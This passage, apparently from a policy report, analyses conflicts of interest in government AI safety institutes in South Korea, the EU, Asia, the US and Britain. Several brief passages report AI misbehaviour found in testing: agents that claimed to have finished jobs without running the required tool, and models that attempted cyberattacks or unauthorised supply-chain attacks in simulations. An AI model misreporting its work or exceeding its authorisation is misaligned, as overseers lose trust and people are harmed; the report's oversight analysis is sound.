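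They also must not share an interest in leniency. Competition gives each company a reason to find faults in the other's model, but a harsh report makes a harsh reply more likely, and the two together might persuade legislators to regulate both companies. Each might therefore do better by going easy on the other. Los Alamos and Livermore have a weaker version of the same problem, since both depend on NNSA funding and on public confidence in the weapons.

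Someone without a competing model therefore has to read both reports. In the weapons reviews, the director who asked for the assessment reads the other laboratory's findings and the designers' response, but is also responsible for the weapon. An AI safety institute could do this job better if it had no product of its own. It could also rerun some of the tests on which the companies disagreed. That would require staff who understood the tests, which is another reason to let the institute build tools and research models.

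### Which kinds of building these arguments support

The case for building is strongest for research models and testing tools. Institutes need the tools to do their work, and other testers can use them too. Training research models gives staff practice at finding hidden abilities and lets them check their methods on models with known faults. Neither requires an institute to have a stake in whether a particular model reaches the market.

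An institute's help with companies' safeguards is worth the conflict of interest it creates if someone else evaluates the safeguards it helped fix. But if the institute began certifying models, it would run into the rules that bar certifiers from advising the companies they certify.

These arguments give little support for training models meant for public or commercial use. An evaluator imitating attackers needs the same abilities they have. Wallace and colleagues assumed that even a well-funded attacker could not train a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch and would start from the released one, which a tester can also do. An institute would learn some things about how people misuse AI by running a popular chatbot, but it could learn much of this from companies' records, and companies would probably share less with a competitor.

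The National Academies recommended a similar compromise for weapons designers. The Academies thought designers would lose their skills if they only analysed designs on computers, and recommended that they compete to design and build prototypes, on the clear understanding that no prototype would enter the stockpile. An AI institute could adopt the same rule for the models it trains.

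## Institutes whose host or ministry also builds models

An institute that trains no models for public use may still belong to an organisation that does. South Korea's AI Safety Institute opened in November 2024 as part of the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute (ETRI), a state research body under the Ministry of Science and ICT. The following year, ETRI joined a team competing to build a national AI model. The same ministry funded and ran the competition and decided which teams stayed in.

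ETRI is a large organisation whose parts did different things, so this is not simply a builder evaluating its own work. The ministry probably has a bigger stake in the results than ETRI does.

### What each part of ETRI did

ETRI worked in a consortium led by NC AI, a company linked to the games publisher NCSoft. ETRI says it was the only government-funded research institute chosen to develop a national model. By December 2025 it was training one with 100 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns). Its Intelligence Information Research Division did the work. One section contributed methods from Eagle, ETRI's own Korean language model, and another worked on audio and video. A third, the Visual Intelligence Research Section, worked on safety and on combining images with text.

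The Visual Intelligence section also released six models of its own, designed to refuse harmful requests. The best known is Safe LLaVA, which answers questions about pictures. ETRI also published a benchmark called HoliSafe-Bench, which has about 1,700 images and more than 4,000 questions and answers. On this benchmark, Safe LLaVA responded safely 93% of the time and a related model 97%. ETRI described the models as up to ten times safer than existing open models.

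ETRI's standards division works on how others should test AI. One of its researchers, Jeon Jong Hong, proposed and co-edited ISO/IEC TS 42119-2, an international standard on testing AI systems published in November 2025. He is also editing a red-teaming standard due in December 2027. ETRI expects countries to use the first standard in official testing and in assessing whether AI systems meet legal requirements.

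The AI Safety Institute is a separate unit with its own director, Kim Myung-joo, and ETRI's accounts of its model-building do not list the institute among the units involved. But The Asia Business Daily reported that when the institute opened, all eight of its staff were on secondment from ETRI, and that it planned to grow to about 30. So the builders and the evaluators had functional separation at most.

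### Who judged the national models

In August 2025 the ministry chose five consortia and set aside about 200 billion won ($136 million) for their computing, data and staff, according to The Korea Times (2025). It planned to eliminate one every six months until two remained. The ministry's National Information Society Agency (NIA) provided the consortia with data, and its National IT Industry Promotion Agency (NIPA) provided the specialised chips.

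The same agencies helped with the judging. NIPA and the ministry worked out the first-stage method with the five teams, as Digital Today reported, and NIA later ran one of the benchmarks. ETRI's team, like the other four, therefore had a say in the rules. The first stage also included individual benchmarks, agreed with the teams, because a common test could not reflect each consortium's aims. Some people worried that these would favour certain companies, but the vice minister said the government had confirmed that they did not, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Fate Determined by Originality Criteria* (2026).

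Any advantage ETRI's position may have given its team did not prevent the team's elimination. On 15 January 2026 the ministry eliminated two teams instead of one. Naver Cloud had scored well enough on benchmarks, but the ministry ruled that it had broken the requirement to train a model from scratch by reusing parts of an existing one. NC AI's team, which included ETRI, scored too low across the benchmark, expert and user evaluations, according to Venture Square's *Naver and NCsoft were eliminated in the first round*. The ministry then offered a second-chance round for one more team. The Financial News' *Backlash after 'Team Korea AI' loses in first round* (2026) reported that NC AI said it was not considering entering. The place went to a start-up, Motif Technologies.

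The second stage, in August 2026, relied more on outsiders. The ministry commissioned Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, to run the largest benchmark, according to *독파모 글로벌 AI 벤치마크 평가 '이변'...후발 주자 모티프 선두(종합)* (서, 2026).

| Part of the score | Points | Who judged | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global benchmark | 25 | Artificial Analysis | Motif, 11.9 |
| Korean benchmark | 15 | NIA | SK Telecom, 13.4 |
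| Expert evaluation | 35 | Ten outside specialists | LG AI Research, 29.5 |
| Professional users | 15 | 49 people, some from AI start-ups | SK Telecom, 11.6 |
| General public | 10 | 185 people | LG AI Research, 7.6 |

Upstage, SK Telecom and LG AI Research advanced, and the ministry eliminated Motif despite its lead on the global benchmark. The ministry plans to choose the final two in February 2027.

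Safety had very little influence on this choice. It was one of seven areas in NIA's benchmark, so if the seven counted equally it was worth about two points in 100. The benchmark scores were also close together. The four teams averaged 13.05 and the best got 13.4, so the worst got at least 12.0. The gap between the best and worst teams across all seven areas was therefore at most 1.4 points. In the user evaluations it was 5.0, according to Money Today's *Second round of the extended match* (2026).

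In November 2026 Kim told ZDNet Korea that the AI Safety Institute had carried out safety evaluations for the project (*김명주 AI안전연구소장 "AI 위험은 이제 시작, 쓰지 않은 사람도 피해자 된다*, 2026). Kim does not say in the interview which models the institute tested or at which stage, and in its published scoring for the second stage the ministry credits the safety questions to NIA. The institute may have advised the ministry or the teams without affecting any team's score. It may also have tested the NC AI model while the institute's host was helping to train that model, which would matter much more for the separation argument.

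### The disputes of August 2026

The ministry faced two complaints about transparency that month, the first about the contest. When it announced the second-stage results on 18 August, it did not disclose which team had led in each category or with what score. It had published the leaders after the first stage, and thought this had given those companies more credit than their scores deserved and risked stigmatising the others. Critics replied that a taxpayer-funded project should show its results. Two days later the ministry released the category leaders in the table above but still withheld total scores and the overall ranking, according to Money Today's *Government, after controversy over 'blind evaluation' of Independent AI Foundation Models*.

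Without the totals, outsiders can't check how close Motif came. They know it won the category scored by an independent company and lost overall on categories that depended more on people's judgement. That may be fine, since the ministry said it wanted to know whether people could use the models and whether a team had tuned its model to a particular test. But because the ministry funds the contestants, it has more need than most judges to publish how the scores added up.

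The second complaint was about the institute, which had evaluated 42 models but tested none of them before release. Money Today's *Can't verify safety before launch?* reported that the ministry confirmed this on 6 August. South Korea had no legal or institutional channel for developers to submit unreleased models for inspection. In the United States and Britain, several leading companies already gave government testers early access.

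The ministry replied that governments very rarely publish evaluations of commercial models. By its count, Britain had done so only in two joint projects with the United States, and Japan, Singapore, the EU and several others had never done so. South Korea's institute, it said, had published results for Kanana, a model from the internet company Kakao. But the question was about the timing of tests, and the ministry did not say whether South Korea would introduce pre-release tests.

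The institute also published little about its tests. In May 2026 it had listed the 42 models it tested between January 2025 and April 2026, with the types of test but no scores (이, 2026, *'깜깜이' 평가 벗는다…AI안전연구소, 모델 성적표 공개 기조로*). People in the industry suspected that it was reluctant to reveal how far Korean models, including those in the national project, lagged behind the big American ones. This is only a suspicion, and an institute can have other reasons to keep scores private, such as a promise to the company. But premise 2 of the separation argument predicts this kind of suspicion, and the institute's position made it easy to believe.

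Kim said in June that the institute would now publish as much as possible unless the company concerned refused. This is an improvement, but a company whose model does badly has the most reason to refuse, so the published results could look better than the full set even if they are all accurate.

### Four conflicts in the Korean case

**Impaired objectivity** was an actual conflict for ETRI's Visual Intelligence section when it scored its own models on its own benchmark. It is only a possible conflict for the AI Safety Institute, depending on whether the institute ever tested a model that ETRI helped train. ETRI lost its stake in the contest when NC AI's team was eliminated, but it also planned that after 2026 it would develop Eagle into a larger multimodal model. If the institute tests that model, it will be evaluating its host's work.

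The ministry has an actual conflict of interest, though an unusual one. It had little reason to prefer SK Telecom to Upstage, because it was funding both, but it needed Korean models in general to look good. It could therefore rank the contestants fairly and still exaggerate how good they all were. The best protection is for an outside tester to compare them with outside models. The ministry paid for such a comparison and, in this case, published the result despite its stake, even though the result was disappointing. Artificial Analysis gave Motif 47 points, against 63 for the leading Claude Opus model, and the government said openly that reaching its goal of 95% of frontier performance would have taken more than 57.

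The evaluation of Kanana is less reassuring. In December 2025 the ministry announced that Kanana had scored better on safety than Meta's Llama 3.1 and Mistral 0.3 in tests using tools developed in South Korea, according to MLex's *South Korea conducts first AI-model safety evaluation in bid to develop expertise* (2025). Both foreign models had come out in mid-2024, so they were well over a year old. The scores may be accurate, but the choice of comparison models favored Kanana, and a tester with no interest in Korean industry might have chosen newer ones.

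**Biased ground rules** are easiest to see in HoliSafe-Bench. The same team made the benchmark, which covers 18 types of harmful content in seven categories, and Safe LLaVA, which has a component that detects about 20 types in seven areas. A model trained to recognise a list of dangers should do well on a test built around a similar list. It might do worse on dangers the team had not thought of, but the test would probably leave those out too. ETRI put the models and the benchmark online, so anyone can rerun the test or write a harder one.

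ETRI's work on international standards creates a weaker form of the same conflict, since an organisation that trains models is helping to decide how everyone should test them. Its Standards Research Division is separate from the division that trains models, and two international committees, one on AI and one on software testing, spent five years on the standard, so it would have been hard to get approval for one that suited only ETRI. The co-editor, Stuart Reid, is an internationally known expert on software testing, but his involvement adds less protection than one might expect because ETRI lists his firm, STA Testing Consulting, among its own start-ups.

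**Unequal access to information** is a possible conflict that will grow if the institute gains access to unreleased models. Kim named this access as the main problem still to solve, and said that companies do not invite the institute in just because it would like to evaluate them. In June 2026 the institute signed a cooperation agreement with OpenAI, and the ministry signed one with Anthropic. A developer that handed over an unreleased model would be giving it to a unit of ETRI, which trains language models and had recently competed to build the national one. There is no sign that anyone has misused such information, but there was little to misuse because there had been no pre-release tests. The institute's published mission and duties do not mention a barrier between its staff and ETRI's model-builders, and a foreign company's lawyers would probably ask for one.

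The institute has asked the government for a test facility that Korean companies would share and that would be cut off from outside networks. It is meant to stop a misbehaving model from harming other systems. It could also protect companies' secrets fairly cheaply if ETRI's builders had no access to it.

Korea AISI has a written **promotional mandate**. Its *Creating a Better Future with Safe and Trustworthy AI* lists helping Korean AI companies to "enhance their competitiveness and expand globally" among the institute's commitments. According to its *AI Safety Policy*, the institute also offers companies consulting on international evaluations, certifications and foreign regulations. A Korean company could therefore get advice on passing a test from the same institute that evaluates its model.

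One of the institute's promotional aims may push it towards strictness. Kim wants other countries to accept Korean test results, so that companies don't have to repeat similar tests in each country. Foreign authorities will accept the results only if they trust the institute, and they would stop if it passed a model that later failed badly abroad. The institute can therefore help exporters in this way only if it is known for strict testing. This pressure works only if people abroad can see the results, which is another reason to worry about a company's right to refuse publication.

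The ministry is under pressure in the other direction. *Urgent Need for K-AI*, in The Asia Business Daily, reports that it was promoting the national models by publicising cases of people already using them, and was preparing a "Korean-style ChatGPT" for the whole population. For 2027 it planned to spend over 6 trillion won on AI performance and infrastructure and less than 30 billion on AI safety and trust, a ratio of 224 to one (박, 2026, *AI 침해·해킹 지속되는데…안전 예산, 성능·인프라와 224배 격차*). The budgets would differ in any case because computing costs far more than testing, but an official in the ministry can still easily tell which programme matters more to the minister.

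### "Not a regulatory agency"

The institute answers many of these worries by saying that it does not regulate anyone. On its opening day Kim said it would be "a collaborative institution, not a regulatory agency", and promised to ensure that Korean companies met no obstacles when expanding abroad. Two years later he repeated that the institute neither permits nor stops a release. It supplies evidence, and companies and the government decide whether to release a model or restrict some of its functions.

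This is a good answer to the claim that the institute already acts as a certifier. Its consulting would break the rules for product certifiers described earlier, but those rules do not apply to a body that only advises. It is a weaker answer to concerns about trust, because the institute's evidence may be the only independent check when the government makes the decision and also owns or funds the model. The institute has helped evaluate AI systems before the National Assembly and Kakao deployed them. If a ministry asks for the same service before it launches a national chatbot, people will treat a favourable report as permission, whatever the institute calls it.

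Taking the institute out of ETRI would solve only part of the problem. It would remove the host's possible conflict of interest and make a firewall more credible. But the ministry would still fund the national models, promote them and control the institute's budget, so the larger conflict would remain. A cheaper first step would be to have a foreign institute repeat the Korean tests on any state-funded model and publish both sets of results without giving the developer a veto.

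### The European Union's AI Office

Unlike South Korea's institute, the European Commission can force companies to act. It also spends public money on building European AI. The Commission set up its AI Office in 2024, and AISI Japan notes that the office also does the work of a safety institute. The office is part of the Commission department responsible for digital policy, not a separate legal body.

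At its launch the office had five units. One dealt with regulation and compliance, and another with AI safety. The other three, which covered excellence in AI and robotics, innovation and policy coordination, and AI for the benefit of society, mainly encouraged people to develop or use AI. The office therefore has functional separation between promoting AI and overseeing it, with a single head in charge of both.

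The EU's AI Act has placed duties on providers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Under Articles 91 to 93, it can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Article 101 allows fines of up to 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

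The Commission pays for computing centres that European AI companies can use, and it helps fund OpenEuroLLM, a consortium of universities, companies and computing centres that trains open language models. The Commission could therefore find itself investigating a competitor of a model it has subsidised.

The obvious criticism is that the office has no protection from a superior with conflicting aims. The EU is stricter with its member states on air traffic, where supervisors may not take instructions from a superior who also controls the service they supervise. The AI Act requires national authorities to use their powers independently and impartially, but does not make the AI Office independent of the Commission. The commissioner responsible for the office has "tech sovereignty" in her title and will be judged partly on whether Europe has successful AI companies.

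Defenders of the arrangement point out that the Commission has enforced competition law for decades while also promoting European industry, and that companies can challenge its fines in the EU's Court of Justice, which can cancel or reduce them. They add that a scientific panel of independent experts can alert the office to a dangerous model, so the office can't easily ignore a risk the panel has noticed. The Act also avoids one case of self-review. When an EU institution provides or uses an AI system covered by the Act, it is supervised by the European Data Protection Supervisor, which is separate from the Commission.

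The practical conflict is probably small for now. The Act's strictest duties apply to models with systemic risk, which it presumes when the computing used in training exceeds a very high threshold. The most powerful models come from American and Chinese companies, and publicly funded European ones have been much smaller. The office will therefore spend most of its time on models that the Commission did not fund. This reduces the risk that it favors the Commission's own models, but it could still be too hard on foreign rivals, or be accused of this by their governments. An American company facing a large fine has an incentive to point to the Commission's spending on European models. Courts can correct an unfair fine, but only after a long case, and they cannot help if the office never opens an investigation.

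A separate European agency would answer the charge more fully, but it would need its own AI specialists. The office already has to share its specialists with the Commission's other programmes and compete for recruits with companies that pay more. The office rarely has to judge a model the Commission has funded, so a rule for those cases might be enough. Article 92 already lets the Commission appoint outside experts to evaluate a model, and the Commission could promise always to use them when it has funded the model or a direct competitor.

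### Singapore, Japan, India and China

**Singapore** keeps its testers and builders in different universities. In 2024 it designated the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University as its AI safety institute. The country's best-known public models, the SEA-LION family for South-East Asian languages, come from AI Singapore, a national programme hosted by the National University of Singapore. Both receive government funding.

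In the first half of 2026, Singapore's institute also worked with South Korea's to test whether AI agents leaked sensitive data while carrying out ordinary instructions. Agents that were good at their tasks were not always good at protecting data, and some claimed to have finished a job without running the tool it required. The published report calls the models A, B and C, so it helps researchers more than buyers. But the two institutes, which have different hosts, have shown that they can run a test together. Singapore's could ask South Korea's to check a Singaporean model, and South Korea's could ask the same for a Korean one.

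**Japan's** institute lets companies that make models help shape the evaluation tools it builds. In October 2025 it set up a task force to improve its open-source testing software. AISI Japan's *AIセーフティ評価環境 検討タスクフォース 検討報告書（2025年度版）* (2026) says the members are businesses with experience of developing or running AI. They include NTT and SB Intuitions, a SoftBank company, both of which develop Japanese language models. The task force warned against both unsafe AI and AI that is safe but too inconvenient for anyone to want.

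Developers know a lot about what makes a test practical, and they are likely to worry more than the public does about the second kind of failure. This is a mild form of biased ground rules. Because several competitors sit on the task force, it is hard for one of them to tilt the tests towards its own model, though they may all prefer tests that are easy to pass. The institute also released the tools and data publicly, according to AISI Japan's *AISIの活動状況（2025年度）*, so critics can look for what is missing. It tried out its red-teaming guide on a prototype AI system. This is building for research, and it gives the institute no product to defend.

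**India** tests and builds AI under the same programme. In January 2025, the electronics and IT ministry announced an AI safety institute as a network of universities and other partners under the IndiaAI Mission. The mission also gives Indian companies subsidised computing to train national models, and it chose Sarvam AI first. The researchers who do the testing work for their own universities, which gives them some independence from the mission, but their funding and assignments come from a programme whose success depends partly on those models. In a similar arrangement, India's vaccine regulator and the developer of Covaxin both answered to the health ministry.

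In **China**, some laboratories both build and evaluate models. The country presents the China AI Safety and Development Association, a network of existing organisations launched in early 2025, as its counterpart to other countries' institutes. One member, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, trains the InternLM models and also evaluates the safety of AI models. Another, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, trains models and runs a public evaluation platform. These laboratories can therefore evaluate their own models and those of their competitors, but only a separate body, the Cyberspace Administration of China, can keep a chatbot off the Chinese market. It requires providers to register generative AI services before offering them to the public.

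## Dependence on ministers and companies in the United States and Britain

The American and British institutes depend on politicians, who choose their leaders and set their budgets, and on companies, which decide whether to show them a model before release. Either group can reward an institute for a mild report or punish it for a harsh one. Both institutes therefore have a stake in their test results, even though neither trains models for sale or belongs to a laboratory that does.

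### Three names in three years

A year after the Biden administration announced it, the US AI Safety Institute had about a dozen staff and $10 million, according to Araujo and colleagues. It aimed to advance the science of AI safety, spread good practice and support others in the field. In June 2025 the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and redirected its work towards national security and the needs of industry.

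On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed an order replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). Within two weeks news agencies were calling the centre CAISSI. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes a similar move from safety towards security in the United States and Britain.

Congress took no part in these changes because no law sets out the centre's duties. A Commerce Secretary can therefore tell the centre to look for different dangers, or fewer of them.

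### The events of 2026

In April 2026 the Commerce Department picked Collin Burns, a former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher, to run CAISI, but he lasted only four days. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) cites sources who said the department chose someone else while Burns was still being onboarded. According to MeriTalk's *Trump Administration Taps Chris Fall to Lead CAISI*, the Washington Post reported that the White House had him removed after realising that he had worked for Anthropic.

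A government could reasonably hesitate to put someone who recently worked for a company in charge of testing that company's models. But keeping Burns out of those tests would have dealt with the problem, and the administration was already quarrelling with Anthropic over military uses of its models.

His replacement, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. A Commerce Department official told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that the appointment was always meant to be temporary. The director of NIST, the centre's parent agency, took over as acting head, and in November the centre still had no permanent one.

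The centre also became less open. In May the department removed, without explanation, a section of its website about testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. In June the administration told CAISI to stop publishing its reports on models but allowed it to continue testing them internally, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which summarised a Wall Street Journal story. Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, was among the officials who gave the instruction.

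There is a reasonable case for some secrecy, since a detailed report on how a model breaks into computer networks could help people who want to do the same, but that would not justify withholding everything. Ro Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman, complained that CAISI had stopped publishing its findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models. Those findings would be of little use to a hacker. The Republican senator Ted Budd (2026) asked the White House to let the centre publish as much as possible. He valued its reports on the Chinese company DeepSeek because they helped American businesses avoid unsafe software.

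Despite the halt, the centre and UK AISI published a joint assessment in July of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, and found that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks. One report is not enough to show that the centre can publish only on foreign models, but if that were the policy, readers would get a lopsided picture even if every report were accurate.

Officials have also kept the rules for testing secret. On 2 June Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up a classified process for measuring how good models are at cyberattacks. Participating developers give the government access to the most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to selected partners. CBS News (2026) reported that the White House finalised a voluntary testing framework in August but had not released it by 10 September.

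Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that no outsider gets a chance to catch a mistake. The NSA sells no models, so it has no product to favour, but it does have a reason to defend its own standard.

### Moving closer to the White House

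On 12 October Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, head of the Office of Science and Technology Policy. About six months earlier, Lutnick had invited both men to help manage the centre. If these accounts are right, an official who told the centre to stop publishing was already one of its managers.

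The Associated Press followed in November with *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), published by ABC News. Two former government officials, speaking anonymously, said the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre.

Critics worry that the White House could alter or suppress findings to please the technology industry. An informal reporting line makes this harder to detect, because it may leave no written instruction for Congress or an inspector general to find. The EU bars air traffic supervisors from taking instructions from a superior who also controls the service, but the United States has no equivalent rule for its AI safety institute.

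Others think the centre could gain influence and perhaps money. A White House official said that coordination problems with the Commerce Department showed that the centre's leaders needed to be closer to decisions. Transformer's account of June gives this some support. That month the government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models, which CAISI seems to have tested only days before. Fall reportedly received a briefing on what the models could do, but the centre's evaluations apparently had little effect on the decision. The President's chief of staff, the Treasury Secretary and several business leaders had more influence on it.

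Both readings could be right, since a tester can gain officials' attention and lose its freedom at the same time. Jade Leung, UK AISI's chief technology officer, also advises the Prime Minister on AI, and the institute still publishes, which suggests that closeness to government need not silence a tester. Publication is therefore a better sign of the centre's independence than whom it reports to. If CAISSI reported to the White House and published an embarrassing result about a leading American model, the second reading would look much stronger.

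A small budget also weakens the centre. The Associated Press put it at $10 million a year, about an eighth of UK AISI's. Transformer, which included a loan, put it at about $15 million for 2026 and UK AISI's at almost six times that. Both ratios imply a budget of $80–90 million for UK AISI, which also has more than three times the staff. The companies' published safety reports on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable list several weaknesses found by UK AISI and none found by CAISI.

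### The Commerce Department's several roles

The Commerce Department's mission is to "create the conditions for economic growth and opportunity for all communities". It promotes American AI and also tests it through the centre. In June 2026 the department used its export control powers, which let the government require a licence before a company supplies a technology to foreigners.

According to the University of Surrey, the department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to supply its two most capable models to foreigners, whatever country they were in. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it disabled the models for everyone. The models became available again when the department lifted the controls on 1 July.

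The department was harsh in this case, although a mandate to promote the industry should make it lenient. In Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), a White House official said that innovation was the government's top priority but "our hands were tied". The article attributed much of the breakdown to personal clashes between officials and Anthropic. The tester's parent department may therefore have a stake against a particular company as well as in the industry's success. A company the government dislikes might then distrust a bad result, and its competitors' customers might distrust good results for those competitors.

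Combining these roles can also make it riskier for a company to show the centre a model. A developer that reveals a weakness to a purely advisory centre gets help fixing it, but if the centre belongs to a department that can stop the model's sale, the weakness could become a reason to stop it. Some companies may then show the centre less. Others may cooperate more out of fear, but they would probably choose their words carefully.

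### The Energy Department's laboratories

Some lawmakers have discussed moving the centre to another department, according to Transformer, partly because Commerce's mission can conflict with safety. One candidate is the Department of Energy, which has national security experts and a supercomputing agreement with AI companies.

The Energy Department's laboratories both build and test AI models. Argonne National Laboratory has been developing AuroraGPT, a family of language models for scientific research. In November 2025 Trump launched the Genesis Mission, which directs the department to build a computing platform for training scientific models. Los Alamos has worked with OpenAI to measure how much OpenAI's models help people with laboratory biology. The department's nuclear security agency also helped Anthropic build a classifier to detect nuclear misuse.

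This conflict is limited, because the laboratories build models mainly for scientists, and a laboratory that tests OpenAI's models for biological risk is evaluating another developer's work. But the department would have a reason to want its own models to look good, and its computing agreements give it a reason to stay on good terms with the companies. Moving the centre there would make it less dependent on a department that promotes trade, but would put it beside people who build models. Contractors run most of the laboratories, so the government could at least use its rules on contractors' conflicts of interest to keep a laboratory from evaluating its own model.

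### What "independent" means after *Slaughter*

The Associated Press called CAISSI "an independent division" of the Commerce Department, but the events of 2026 suggest that it has little independence. The usual American remedy would be an independent agency. In 1935 the Supreme Court held that Congress could stop a President from dismissing members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) over policy disagreements. Congress gave the same protection to members of many other commissions, who serve fixed terms.

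*Trump v. Slaughter* concerned that protection. In March 2025 Trump dismissed Rebecca Slaughter, a Democratic member of the FTC, without accusing her of misconduct. In September the Supreme Court let him keep her out of office while it considered the case. In June 2025 he also dismissed a member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, so the regulator that Congress created to separate nuclear safety from the promotion of nuclear power is vulnerable too.

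A single director would be no better protected from dismissal than a commissioner. The Supreme Court had already ruled in *Seila Law* (2020) that Congress could not protect the sole head of the federal consumer finance regulator from dismissal. A body that only tests models and publishes the results might have a better claim to protection than one that can block a model, because the Court objects to shielding officials who exercise the President's executive power. But the Court might not accept this distinction, so it would be unwise to design an AI institute that relies on it.

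*Slaughter* made no difference to Burns or Fall, who had no such protection to lose. It does limit how far turning the centre into a separate agency would solve its problems. The agency could have its own head and budget, which is all that organisational separation requires, but the President could still replace its head after an unwelcome report.

Congress can protect an agency in other ways. For example, it could require the agency to publish its results by a certain date, and that requirement would also bind any new director. A loyal director could still choose easier tests, but could not lawfully stop publishing the reports.

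### UK AISI's legal position

UK AISI has no law of its own either. Ministers created it by decision, as Rost (2026) notes in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, and changed its mandate twice in its first 15 months. The move from safety to security excluded bias and discrimination from its work. In August 2025 the government was preparing to consult on an AI bill, according to MLex's *UK AI bill must address who defines AI safety, think tank says* (2025). Rost found that no law requiring evaluations had passed by early 2026, and in July the institute still relied on companies' voluntary cooperation.

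AISI has moved from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which promotes British AI, to the Cabinet Office, although its website still lists it under the department. The Cabinet Office works for the Prime Minister, who also wants AI to bring economic growth.

The government has also made agreements with the companies whose models the institute tests. In February 2025, on the day it renamed the institute, it signed a memorandum with Anthropic about using AI in public services. It signed one with OpenAI in July 2025, covering possible investment in British data centres, the use of OpenAI's models in government and closer sharing of technical information with the institute. The memoranda are not legally binding, but ministers hope they will lead to jobs and investment.

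The institute could therefore publish a harsh report on a company while ministers are negotiating with it. Ministers also have a reason to want the institute to look successful. In *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the AI minister cited the institute's work with developers as a sign of how seriously Britain takes responsible AI. A story about flaws a company has fixed suits the minister better than one about flaws it has refused to fix. There is no public evidence that a minister has asked the institute to change a finding.

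### The Ada Lovelace Institute's criticism

The Ada Lovelace Institute's critique of May 2024 called for statutory powers and also criticised the limits on UK AISI's access to models. Three of the four leading developers had not given UK AISI the pre-release access it had requested to their latest models. Companies that did agree usually let testers only send questions to a model and read its answers. Without seeing the training data, testers would struggle to tell whether a model had unforeseen abilities.

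Ada Lovelace Institute researchers also described a possible "bait-and-switch", in which a company gives UK AISI one version of a model and then sells a product built on another. Small changes between the two can undo safety features. The researchers argued that testers should study AI products in use, including Red Box, an AI tool that the British government was trying out on its own staff. UK AISI would then have been examining a product of the government it belonged to.

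The institute partly agreed. It wrote that it was "acutely aware" that models might behave differently outside its tests, and said it had begun research on how models affect users, according to Computer Weekly's *UK AI Safety Institute to open San Francisco branch*. Later that year, the institute also argued that an outside tester has no conflict of interest when it chooses which risks to examine. This is an advantage over a company's own testers, who may care most about failures that would embarrass their employer.

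The institute's later work is a better defence than anything it wrote in 2024. The Star reported that the institute's testers have found major safety gaps in every leading model they examined. CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards* says that OpenAI fixed the weaknesses the institute found in GPT-5 before release, and that the Ada Lovelace Institute itself has called the institute's work "world-leading". A legal right of access might not have produced the same cooperation, because a company that has to hand over a model could do so without also offering prototypes and weekly meetings.

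But good work does not guarantee future access. In July 2026 the Ada Lovelace Institute again criticised the reliance on voluntary cooperation, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026). In 2024 it had wanted UK AISI and other regulators to be able to block a release, but it now wanted a dedicated regulator with powers to compel access, set conditions for release and step in after harm. The change matters because a separate regulator could make demands that would strain UK AISI's relations with companies if UK AISI made them itself.

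### How voluntary access can soften a report

A company can influence an institute's reports without making threats, because everyone at the institute knows that the company can refuse to share its next model. The institute would then learn about that model at the same time as the public.

An invented example shows how this could affect a conscientious team. Suppose each pre-release test leads a company to fix 12 flaws. The team believes there is a 5% chance that the company will refuse the next test if the report is tactful, and a 20% chance if it is blunt. A blunt report would then lose an average of 0.15 × 12 = 1.8 fixes. If the team thinks blunt wording would do less good than 1.8 fixes, it will choose the tactful version to protect the public.

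The team will face the same choice at the next release, and may choose the same way every time. But the 20% is a guess, and an institute that never writes a blunt report can't find out whether the company would have withdrawn. It also misses the benefits that blunt reports might bring over several years, such as companies fixing more flaws before the testers arrive.

The team can soften its findings by leaving out the company's name, waiting until after the launch to publish, or describing a weakness as something the company is working on. It can also spend its time on risks the company is happy to discuss. Because each choice may be defensible and none requires a false statement, the effect is harder to measure than in Gujarat, where researchers could compare an auditor's reading with a second reading from the same chimney.

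UK AISI's record gives mixed evidence of dependence on companies. In May 2024 it published results for five models without naming them or their developers, as Computer Weekly reported. The models were already public, so naming them would not have exposed an unreleased product. But all five were easy to trick, and naming them might have helped people misuse them.

By September 2026 the institute was willing to be more direct. AISI reported that, in simulations, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks on software supply chains more often than earlier OpenAI models. This is good evidence that dependence does not always silence the institute, but outsiders would need to see its drafts to know how many other findings it left out or softened.

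Refusals are also hard to see. If a developer declines to share a model before release, nobody has to tell Parliament or the public, as Rost notes. The 2024 refusals became known because journalists reported them. Araujo and colleagues suggested transparency as a remedy for closeness to industry. A duty to report refusals would be an easy first step. It would give companies a small penalty for refusing and make the institute a little less afraid of losing their cooperation.

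### Access that depends on Washington

In effect, British testers also need the American government's permission, because most leading developers are American. The June 2026 licence requirement covered any foreign person, which on its face included UK AISI's British staff. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* noted the irony that the government made Anthropic cut off American allies after an American policy memo had insisted that no AI supplier should be able to cut off the United States.

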